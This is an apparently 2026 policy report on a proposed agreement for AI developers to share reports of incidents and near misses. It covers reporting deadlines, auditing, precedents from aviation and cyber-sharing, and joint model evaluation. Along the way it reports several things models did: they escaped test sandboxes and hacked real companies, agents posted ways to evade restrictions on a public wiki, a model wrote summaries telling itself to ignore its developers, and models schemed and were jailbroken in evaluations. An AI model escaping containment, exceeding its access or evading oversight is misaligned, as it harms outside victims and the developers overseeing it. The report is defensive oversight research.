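Rivals would care most about the confidential report, and its deadline is also one of the easiest to enforce. The exception in the 30-day step is so wide that a company's lawyers could nearly always find a reason to use it.

The report's contents are harder to settle. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs on why ordinary reports of software flaws are a poor model. When an AI agent uses access it should never have had, Krell says, there is often no patch to issue and no standard identifier to publish. The useful information is how the agent behaved. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, lists data elements for AI incident reports and could supply most of the fields on a reporting form. But Garris, in slides for a US government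 workshop, says it covers harm-related incidents, so developers would have to add fields for intrusions that did no obvious harm.

OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face breach shows why the fields matter. The Record noted that it omitted what data the models had accessed, how long they had been inside and which software they had exploited to get out. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI named the software a week after its first account. Waiting was reasonable because naming a product before its maker has fixed it helps attackers, but a confidential report could at least have told rivals which type of product to check. The most valuable field would probably be a list of every outside contractor and supplier involved, because rivals often use the same ones.

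First reports will also contain mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that Hugging Face later corrected the duration of the attack, the description of the datasets and the role of a third party. A contract should penalize a company for failing to report, but not for an honest error that it corrects once it finds out.

Finally, members must preserve as evidence the model's instructions, the record of its actions, the tools it used, and its identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish, a technology company that has criticized the draft, adds human interventions to the list. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the "harness", the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools, can serve as a flight recorder. The comparison is fair as long as the harness records everything and nobody edits the record. A contract could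 make edits detectable by requiring each developer to regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its logs with the intermediary. The fingerprint discloses nothing about the logs' contents, but logs altered after the deposit would no longer match it.

### The 2026 incidents against the deadline

According to OpenAI (2026), the models that attacked Hugging Face were attempting a test of hacking skill and took test answers from Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI was running the test with some of its usual safeguards off. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, which ended on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible.

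In July, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI staff did not realize their models had broken out "for a second time" until Hugging Face's disclosure. These accounts could both be true if the team noticed the activity without realizing that the models had broken out again.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The tests were exercises in attacking a fictional target. According to the models' instructions, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the contractor that hosted the tests, had left the connection open. The earliest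 cases dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

Meta's case involved the same contractor, Irregular. A Meta model told to hack a fictitious company instead broke into a real one with a website of the same name. Mann reported the intrusion from unnamed sources in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed it on 5 August. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had described. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had also attacked a real website during a test at Irregular.

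Google was the last to disclose. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, in another test by Irregular. Willison notes that Google knew of the intrusions in July but confirmed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

For each incident, the table compares the date of the developer's first public account with the date four business days after the developer learned of the incident, counting from the following day.

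| Incident | Developer learned of it | First public account | SAFE's four-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Disputed | 21 July | Met if OpenAI learned on or after 15 July |
| Anthropic's three cases | 24 July, after a first suspicion on 23 July | 30 July | Met on the last day; missed by one day if the first suspicion counts |
| OpenAI's case at Irregular | Unclear | 5 August | Met if OpenAI learned on or after 30 July |
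| Meta's case at Irregular | Unclear | 5 August | Met if Meta learned on or after 30 July |
| Google's three cases | July | 18 September | Missed by at least six weeks |

These results are for public disclosure, while the draft would require only a confidential report, and any of the companies might have told a rival privately before telling the public. The comparison is still a reasonable test of the deadline, which looks workable. Anthropic went from its first search to a long public account in a week, and a two-line confidential notice would have taken much less time.

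The table also shows that compliance can depend on when the reporting period starts. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face case, OpenAI either complied or didn't depending on a day or two's difference in when somebody at the company understood what had happened. The two cases that surfaced on 5 August are just as sensitive to the start date. Anthropic had told Irregular about the problem on 27 July and published on 30 July. Meta and OpenAI disclosed on the last permitted day if they learned of their own cases from Anthropic's post, but they were late if Irregular had warned them earlier in the week.

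Google's case is the only clear failure to report, and the draft is designed to exclude the defence Google gave. Google said that the intrusions did not warrant public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it worked out that the company was real. Under SAFE, Google would still have had to report the intrusions, and both facts would belong in the report. Google might reasonably reply that it objected to publicity and would have sent a confidential notice, but a duty to report to rivals would have tested whether it would.

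A deadline that runs from discovery also rewards a company for not looking for incidents. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in April, but the company still met the deadline because it didn't look until July. The remedy is another process duty, a promise to search the logs of risky tests at fixed intervals. Anthropic's experience suggests that these searches can be quick, since it found all three incidents by the second day of its review. It may have been unusually fast, though, because it already knew what kind of failure to look for.

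### What an outsider could prove

A rival that alleges a breach of the duty to report must prove that an intrusion happened, and the victim's records help a great deal with this. Hugging Face published a detailed technical timeline of the attack before OpenAI finished its own investigation. An arbitrator could compare such a timeline with the date the intermediary received a report, and would need OpenAI's files only to determine when the company learned of the attack.

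The SAFE draft's duty to notify the affected organization makes the duty to report to rivals easier to enforce. Once Anthropic had told two companies that its models had been inside their systems, those companies became potential witnesses, and Anthropic could not have hidden the incidents from its rivals without risking discovery. The contract could make enforcement easier still by requiring each notice to a victim to mention the agreement and give the intermediary's address.

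A developer that tells nobody at all is much harder to catch, since victims often notice nothing. In two cases involving OpenAI's agents, the evidence was there, but somebody had to look for it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, looked for the agents on its sites only after other reports of their activity. It found edits that appear to have started on 12 May, and these became public in October. The agents also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May, and three outside researchers published an account of the attack in September.

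Other victims notice an attack without learning who was behind it. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package, which the package registry's security systems automatically removed after about an hour. Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that the registry knew an AI developer's test was responsible. Even Hugging Face, which understood that AI models had attacked it, could not tell whose they were. So a victim's log is good evidence that an intrusion happened, but it often can't establish which developer was responsible unless that developer's own records match it.

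Victims are also not parties to the contract, so an arbitrator usually can't order them to produce evidence, and a company that left a password exposed may prefer to keep quiet. This seems manageable, because a victim that wants compensation or an explanation has a reason to talk. The long delays before intrusions are discovered are a bigger problem. A contract that allowed complaints only within three months of an intrusion would have ruled out complaints about the RubyGems attack, so the period should probably be at least two years.

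The duty's verifiability is medium on this report's scale, but high where the victim detected the intrusion or the developer told the victim about it. Only OpenAI's internal messages could resolve the dispute over what the company knew. Unless an outsider is allowed to read such messages, a rival could prove flagrant breaches, such as a delay of weeks, but not borderline ones.

### What the law already requires

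Several governments already require frontier developers to report incidents, though mostly more serious ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days for these reports.

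| Rule | Main events covered | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with a model; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
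| **RAISE Act** | Broadly similar critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | New York State |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
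| **SAFE draft** | Unauthorized access to an outside system, whether or not it did harm | Four business days | The exchange |

SAFE's deadline is longer than New York's, and longer than Europe's for an attack on critical infrastructure. The draft differs mainly in its threshold. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so state officials could say that the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold. Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's cases, in which nobody was hurt, would probably fall below it too. European law covers more of these incidents, and OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but a regulator could still doubt that a brief entry into a small company's system is "serious".

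A report to rivals would also reach people who can act on it. California keeps the reports it receives confidential and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, so a developer's competitors might wait a year for a vague account of a problem that also affects their own systems. In July 2026 one developer's warning worked much faster and did not require a regulator. OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach on a Tuesday, Anthropic began searching its records that Thursday, and by Friday it had found three intrusions of its own.

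That warning was public, however, and an advocate of openness could argue that developers should publish everything. Publication also reaches victims and researchers, who never see a private report. A confidential channel is most useful for incidents that a company would rather not publish. If Google had told its rivals in early July that a test at Irregular had reached real companies, they could have checked their own tests there weeks before Anthropic did. Google may not have known until later in July, which would have made the gain smaller.

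Developers could get some of the same benefit more easily through their contracts with testing companies. Each contract could require the tester to tell all its clients about a fault that affects more than one of them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes how a single start-up, Irregular, came to be involved in the hacks by Meta's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Such a clause would have covered those cases without any agreement between competitors, but not the Hugging Face breach, which started inside OpenAI.

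The US government may also take over some of the work of warning rival developers. If the disclosure process that the White House ordered in October passes warnings on to the other developers, a separate report to rivals would add less. Developers could then satisfy both duties with one document, removing from the competitors' copy anything that the government needs but competitors shouldn't see.

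### The record of cyber-sharing centres

Competitors in other industries have long shared warnings about cyberattacks. In 1998 the Clinton administration encouraged operators of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Banks opened theirs the following year, and electricity companies, hospitals and many other industries now have one. A member that sees an attack sends the centre technical traces of it, such as the address it came from, and the centre distributes them to the other members.

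These centres have lasted, which is evidence that rivals can keep up such an arrangement, but it doesn't show that most members contribute. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses a mathematical model to show why they might not. Sharing lets every company reach a given level of security at lower cost, but each does better still by taking the others' information and withholding its own, so the exchange tends to fail unless something rewards contribution. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) finds, also using a model, that sharing is worth more when companies sell close substitutes, and that larger companies gain more from it. This is encouraging for frontier developers, which are large and sell close substitutes, but a model of what companies would gain doesn't prove that they will share.

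The best public numbers come from a related scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing, through which the US Department of Homeland Security exchanges threat data with companies and other organizations, including some ISACs. The federal technology news site Nextgov reported in 2018 that about 190 organizations outside the federal government received the data and only six contributed any. In 2024 the department's inspector general found that the volume shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important federal agency had stopped contributing. Congress had given this kind of sharing legal protection in 2015, so fear of lawsuits can't fully explain why so few contributed. Organizations could also easily receive data without contributing, and none lost access for doing so.

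American power companies must report certain cyber incidents to their sector's centre, the E-ISAC. The original rule covered only attacks that compromised or disrupted an essential task, and for 2016 the companies reported none. In Order 848 (2018), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission contrasted this with the 59 energy-sector incidents that a federal response team handled that year, and ordered a broader rule. Since 2021, companies have had to report successful compromises within an hour of identifying them and attempted ones by the end of the next day.

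The power companies may have reported no incidents and still complied perfectly, since they could read the rule as covering very little. That is a problem for anyone drafting a duty for AI developers. Order 848 is therefore a good argument for SAFE's broad trigger, which needs no proof of harm. It is also evidence that an industry can sustain a compulsory duty to report to a shared centre, with a one-hour deadline and penalties. But a regulator imposed that duty, and most power companies don't compete for the same customers as closely as AI developers do.

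A more basic difference is that a bank reporting an attack to its ISAC is a victim and faces only slight embarrassment, whereas OpenAI's report about Hugging Face admitted that its own models had attacked someone else. Cyber-sharing centres have little experience of members reporting their own wrongdoing, so they are a precedent of medium strength at best for this duty. They offer better support for setting up a system of rapid, standardized reports than for assuming that rivals will use it when they are at fault.

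### The competitive cost

Staff time is the smallest burden of a reporting duty. An initial report could fit on a page, and a responsible developer would do most of the investigation behind it anyway. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious records, and OpenAI accepted slower research while it tightened its controls. Those delays were burdensome, but they came from fixing the problem rather than reporting it.

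An incident report may also reveal information about a developer's unreleased models. OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face breach told competitors that it had a model more capable than its best public one, and OpenAI later had to clarify that this was a research prototype with no planned release. Anthropic likewise mentioned an unreleased test model. Rivals could use such details to learn how far ahead a competitor is. A contract could limit this by letting the report describe a model only as released or unreleased, with its name available to an investigator. But both companies published these facts voluntarily, so they presumably considered the loss tolerable.

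The greater harm from reporting is probably to a company's reputation. Meta's confirmation drew a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) that questioned its safeguards, its containment of models and its approval of tests with reduced protections. A confidential report wouldn't attract that attention unless somebody leaked it, but competitors would still know about the incident. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report and then listed how its own incidents differed, including that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. The comparison was relevant and may well have been fair, but a customer choosing between the two companies might remember it, and a company that expects such comparisons will hesitate to report. Limits on use like the Frontier Model Forum's should therefore rule out any public mention of another member's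 confidential report.

Legal exposure is harder to contain. Under the draft, regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, and TinyFish warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the records that members preserve for the exchange. If the victim of an intrusion already knows about it, the added exposure is modest, because the victim can sue whether or not rivals hear about it. The added exposure is greater if the victim noticed nothing. But SAFE also requires the developer to notify that victim, which creates far more legal risk than a confidential note to Google would.

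Overall the competitive disadvantage is medium, but it is greater for careful developers. A developer that runs many risky tests and searches its logs thoroughly will file more reports than a careless one, and will look worse for it. Publishing or circulating only the number of reports would make this worse. Members could reduce the unfairness by exchanging the number of test runs each has searched along with the number of incidents it found. Anthropic's three incidents would then appear beside its 141,006 runs, and a rival that reports none would have to say how many runs it searched.

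## A duty to share near misses that no outsider saw

When a model tries to break out of a test and fails, often only the developer knows. An intrusion usually leaves records on the victim's computers, but a failed breakout has no victim, so a rival that suspects the developer of hiding such events has almost no evidence to show an arbitrator.

Near misses are still worth pursuing. Jacob Krell, the security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, expects them to be the most valuable part of SAFE because "an agent that probes a boundary and fails never gets published". They are also probably much more common than harmful events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a developer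 that hears only about its rivals' disasters will miss most of what it could learn from those rivals.

### Which events to report

Defining a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not would include almost any mishap, so a contract needs a narrower definition. The OECD keeps a public record of AI events that separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly might. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) classifies the closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team as a hazard. This is reasonable for a public record, but a contract that counted every reorganization would be unworkable. Wei and Heim separate issues, which are dangerous conditions in a system, from near misses, which are events. A contract should cover only events, because an event has a date and usually a log.

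The parties should also consider who else has a record of a near miss. A failed attack on a live website is a near miss that may appear in the site's own logs. The parties could put such cases under the same four-day deadline as incidents, since a failure to report on time would be about as easy to prove. Near misses that stay inside the developer's systems need different treatment.

Even an event in public view can go unnoticed for months. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents turned a German-language site for programmers into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. The Next Web reports that OpenAI knew about this but did not disclose it, and that outside researchers found the agents' 15,000 edits. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the case did not clearly fit either of the EU code's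 reporting categories, security breaches and serious harm. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover such events either.

Failed attempts by agents to cross a boundary are a hard case because they are so common. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour, including failed attempts to get past safeguards. Some came from tests designed to make models misbehave. In one set of Anthropic's tests, the model could complete its task only by escaping from the sandbox, a closed testing area, and it tried to in 1.5 per cent of runs. If developers had to report every attempt, 100,000 runs at that rate would produce 1,500 reports, and rivals would soon stop reading them.

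A dangerous answer caught by a filter raises a similar problem. The filter worked, and a popular chatbot's filters may catch such answers thousands of times a day. But the model should have refused to write the answer, so one safeguard had already failed.

A single rule could sort most of these cases. Each developer would give the neutral intermediary a list of its safeguards in advance and say what each is meant to stop. It would then report a near miss individually if the event got past a listed safeguard by a method it had not yet reported, or if something not on the list stopped the event, such as an engineer who happened to be looking. It would include other near misses in a quarterly total. A probe that failed at the first safeguard would only add to the total. A trick that got past the model's refusals would require one report, however many of the resulting answers the filter then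 caught. The list would have to name specific software and procedures, because a developer could use an entry such as "staff vigilance" to avoid individually reporting almost any near miss that an employee caught by chance.

A training run stopped because of odd behaviour fits the rule less well, since nobody may know whether harm was possible. In a statement quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI described unwanted behaviour in an internal model that its existing evaluations had not captured. Lawyers could argue at length about whether that was a near miss. The decision to stop a run is easier to date, but a duty triggered only by stopping would not cover a developer that saw the same behaviour and continued. Any written recommendation by staff to stop should therefore also trigger the duty. News of a halted run would tell rivals a good deal about a developer's release schedule, so the intermediary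 should describe the behaviour but withhold the date and the model's identity.

Vague wording makes a reporting duty easier to evade. Wei and Heim describe how, when rules were unclear about which defect documents to hand over, American car makers denied that problems were safety-related. One later recalled cars for those same problems.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

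The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that crash. According to NASA, the US space agency, it has run the system since April 1976 with funding from the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA did not run it itself because it recognized that its enforcement role would put people off, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The process has five steps:

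1. **Filing:** a pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else involved describes what went wrong, however minor it seemed.
2. **Receipt:** NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the person's name and returns it as proof of filing.
3. **Analysis:** specialists read the report, sometimes phone the person for details, and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards.
4. **Removal of identities:** NASA strips out names and other identifying details before the report enters the database. TinyFish says that no reporter's identity has ever leaked.
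5. **Limited immunity:** if the FAA later pursues the pilot over the same event, the pilot can show the receipt and avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

The immunity is fairly narrow. It covers only inadvertent violations that did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have filed the report within ten days. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but a separate regulation stops it from using the report itself as evidence unless there was an accident or a crime.

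The system has received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's safety newsletter, *CALLBACK*, and averaged 11,000 a month in the first part of 2025, according to Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). This volume is strong evidence that pilots trust the system, but weaker evidence that it saves lives. Wei and Heim conclude that the system has helped the industry learn about safety, partly by providing information that no other source had. It is harder to say how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

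### What changes when the reporter is a company

American railways tried to copy ASRS. NASA also runs their version, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, but each railway must first sign an agreement with the rail regulator. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and that some of those left because they thought it ineffective. This is the closer precedent for frontier developers, since a company would again have to decide whether to let reports leave the company. The precedent for a near-miss duty is of medium strength, because individuals have sustained the practice for half a century but companies have been much less willing.

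The neutral intermediary is the feature that transfers best to AI development. A developer is more likely to be frank with a body that neither regulates it nor sells a competing model. The Linux Foundation says SAFE should operate neutrally, though TinyFish points out that the draft lacks an independent organization to hold the data.

Removing identities works less well. A pilot's report is one of thousands that month, but in an agreement between six developers, each can rule itself out and guess among the other five. A description of the test may reveal which one sent the report. The intermediary could release reports in quarterly batches and describe only the behaviour, but this would delay warnings. A developer reporting an urgent flaw would probably have to accept that its rivals will work out where the report came from.

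Immunity is the hardest feature to copy. The FAA can promise to waive a penalty because the FAA would have imposed it. Rival developers can promise only not to use a report against the developer that filed it, for instance by suing over it or quoting it to a customer. Their contract can't bind a regulator or an injured third party. It could still copy the FAA's exclusions, withdrawing this limited protection if the developer acted deliberately, caused harm or reported late.

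ASRS also depends on protecting the pilot who made the mistake in return for reporting it. An engineer who notices a model behaving strangely gains nothing personally when the company reports it. A contract could come closer to ASRS by letting employees file reports directly with the intermediary.

### The cost of candour

SAFE has no safe harbour, which is a legal rule that protects people who share information in good faith from specified penalties. According to Axios, SAFE's backers are betting that the security industry's habit of sharing will be enough, and a vice president at Nvidia said there had been "very little pushback". But the companies with the most to disclose had little reason to push back, because they had not joined the alliance behind the draft.

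Events that autumn made disclosing a near miss look riskier. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating both companies. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that can precede a lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to compel top executives to testify.

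The request for marketing materials matters because the FTC can act against deceptive practices. If a company advertises a model as safe while its own files describe repeated escapes, those files could be evidence that it misled customers. Curi's source expected third-party AI organizations to receive demands later. An intermediary that held every developer's near-miss reports would be an obvious recipient.

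The FTC can already demand a developer's internal records, so sharing creates only part of this exposure. It adds a clear summary of the failure in the company's own words, which is much easier to use in court than thousands of pages of logs. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to write as little as possible. Wei and Heim note that companies that fear litigation may keep less documentation, which would hurt their own safety work as well as their rivals'. They also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

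A good safe harbour would protect the report but not the facts in it. A court could still obtain the original logs, and a victim could still sue, but nobody could use the summary the developer sent to the intermediary. A broader safe harbour would let companies hide damaging facts by reporting them. Manufacturers have already used protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public.

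Only legislators could grant such protection against regulators and outside plaintiffs. The competitive harm from detailed near-miss reports is high without it, particularly for a company that would otherwise have kept no written account. The protection would probably reduce the harm only to medium, because rivals would still learn about weaknesses and unreleased models.

### What an auditor could check

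A near miss itself is hard to verify, but a contract can require procedures that make near misses hard to hide. The simplest is to keep logs. The contract could require each developer to keep its test records for two years and deposit a digital fingerprint of each one with the intermediary, as it would for its incident logs. A developer that failed to produce a matching file when an auditor asked would be in breach, whatever the record contained. This duty is easy to verify for any record with a fingerprint on deposit.

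A staffed reporting channel is also easy to check. OpenAI set one up in September 2026 and described it in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety staff then assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, while complex ones take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

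OpenAI launched the framework with six cases. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 that contained instructions to ignore its developers' messages. It is encouraging that a developer published this voluntarily, but OpenAI also chooses the track, and legal or security concerns can delay publication. A contract could require the developer to number every flag and record who reviewed it and why they did or did not report it. An auditor could then submit a fictitious concern and check how the developer handles it.

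Neither procedure helps if staff never flag an event, so auditors also need to read a random sample of the test records. Suppose they read a fraction *f* of the records, and the developer has hidden *k* events. The chance of missing any one event is 1 − *f*, so the chance of missing all of them is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

| Share of records sampled | 1 hidden event | 5 hidden events | 20 hidden events |
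|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| **10%** | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| **30%** | 30% | 83% | Over 99% |

Sampling is much more likely to expose repeated concealment than a single lie. Anthropic, for example, reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into outside systems in six of 141,006 runs. An auditor who read a random tenth of those runs would have had a 47 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the six.

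The formula assumes that the auditors choose at random from a complete list and that the developer can't predict their choice. The deposited fingerprints would help, because they fix the list before the auditors choose. The formula also assumes that each hidden event is in a separate file. If all five were in the same file, the chance of catching any of them with a 10 per cent sample would fall from 41 to 10 per cent. An event spread over many files would be easier to catch.

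The most doubtful assumption is that auditors recognize a near miss when they read one. If they recognize only half of them, the 41 per cent chance falls to about 23 per cent. Auditors would need to understand both the test and the model, because the developer may have asked the model to attempt a break-in.

Reading the records of a tenth of Anthropic's runs, about 14,100, would take one person more than a year at ten minutes each. Auditors could use an AI model to screen the records, but it might miss the same things as the developer's own monitoring. They could instead concentrate on the riskiest tests. If these made up a third of all records, the same effort would cover 30 per cent of them and raise the chance of catching a single hidden event among them from 10 per cent to 30. The auditors would still need to sample some of the rest, or developers would have a reason to label risky tests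 as routine.

A company can overlook its own near misses, as OpenAI may have done when its models attacked Hugging Face, so an unreported near miss would not prove that anyone hid it. The contract should therefore penalize a company only when it fails to report an event that its staff flagged, and should treat an overlooked event as a reason to improve the search. Auditors would need access to the internal flags to tell the two apart, so this part of the duty has medium verifiability.

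### Employees and report counts

Employees can report events that a random sample misses, and the same arithmetic applies to them. If twenty people know about a hidden event and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. The true figure is likely to be lower, because colleagues who share a manager and own stock in the same company probably don't decide independently.

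Engineers also need permission to contact the intermediary. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns lists disclosing information to third parties without authorization, and taking internal information out of the company, as misconduct. Such rules are normal, but an engineer who sent a test log to the intermediary might break them. Each developer should therefore authorize its employees in writing to contact the intermediary, and promise not to dismiss or sue them for doing so. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who warn the authorities or their own managers about catastrophic risks, but it does not extend that protection to reports made to a private intermediary.

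Even a well-protected channel will stop receiving reports if people treat a high number of them as a sign of danger. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a voluntary reporting programme for small airlines, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its mid-year review suggested that safety might have improved or that people might be reporting less. The *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls the lower volume encouraging but says the foundation will watch for "reporting fatigue". If an organization that wants reports can't tell whether a drop reflects better safety or less reporting, a customer comparing two AI companies can't either.

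Rewarding high counts would be no better, since a developer could file hundreds of trivial reports. The intermediary should publish only the combined total for all members. It should judge each company privately by the share of near misses in the audit sample that the company's staff had already flagged. A developer that had flagged 45 of the 50 near misses in its sample would score better than one that had flagged one of five, even though it had ten times as many near misses.

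## Joint evaluation of each other's models

A duty of joint evaluation would require a developer to allow testing of its models for the benefit of its rivals. Reports of incidents and near misses describe what a model has already done, so a developer that wants to know what a rival's model might do has to test it or rely on somebody who has.

The companies could test each other's released models, which is the easiest arrangement because anyone can buy access to them. They could test each other's unreleased models, which would give warnings early enough to act on but would also show each company much of its competitors' plans. Or they could agree on one outside tester to examine everyone's models and share only its conclusions.

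### The exchange of summer 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the first public exchange of this kind. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Two of these, o3 and o4-mini, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were ordinary chat models.

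| What OpenAI tested | How | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| **Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's** | Hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to extract it | Both Claude models and o3 scored a perfect 1.000 |
| **Resisting jailbreaks** | Asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | The reasoning models and Claude mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
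| **Not inventing facts** | Asked factual questions without letting the model search the web | Claude refused up to 70 per cent of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more errors |
| **Not scheming** (lying, cheating on a task or underperforming on purpose) | Staged 13 scenarios and ran each 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; the two companies' models hardly differed overall |

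Some findings were specific enough to be useful. Both Claude models were vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about history. They would explain which tactics for promoting racism had been most effective "in the past", while o3 usually resisted this. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 susceptible to misuse, and OpenAI accepted that its models had room for improvement there. OpenAI also valued Anthropic's stranger scenarios, including ones about spirituality and whistleblowing, because its own researchers had concentrated on other things. A rival's main advantage as a tester is probably that it overlooks different problems than the developer does.

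OpenAI acknowledged that it had designed most of the scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models, so they were not a fair comparison between companies. It also acknowledged that the software grading the jailbreak answers made many mistakes. After checking by hand, OpenAI concluded that these mistakes explained most of the small gap between Claude and its own reasoning models. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a correction in a competitor's favour, since Anthropic would have struggled to find the error without seeing the graded answers.

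The results also came too late to affect any release. Customers were already using all six models when the tests began, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published the results on 27 August.

Neither company appears to have published a second exchange by early December 2026. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety. That work may include testing, but no results seem to be public. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments. One of the researchers works at Anthropic and another at the UK's AI Security Institute, but the paper doesn't present the work as an exchange between rivals. A single exchange, with no duty to repeat it, is weak evidence that competitors would continue the practice.

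### What the contract would say

Even professional testers often work under poor conditions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. An arbitrator could do little with a word like that, so a contract between developers should state dates, versions and permissions. One workable set of terms would be:

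| Term | Rivals test released models | Rivals test unreleased models | One outside tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model version** | The version on sale | The version the developer intends to release | Any major version, including those in use only inside the company |
| **Access** | The public interface, without the usual usage limits | A supervised room at the developer's offices | Roughly what the developer's own risk staff have |
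| **Safeguards off** | Filters that block requests or answers | The same filters | Any safeguard the tester names, with a second run with everything on |
| **Time** | 30 days from release | At least 20 business days before release | Continuous |
| **Who sees the results** | The developer first, then all members | The developer; other members receive only urgent warnings | The developer sees everything; members see the conclusions |
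| **Right to publish** | The tester, after giving the developer 14 days to reply | The tester, but only a summary agreed with the developer, after release | The tester; the developer can redact only listed types of information |

Developers need a written right of access to each other's models, even those already on sale. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A contract would let a rival insist on that exception.

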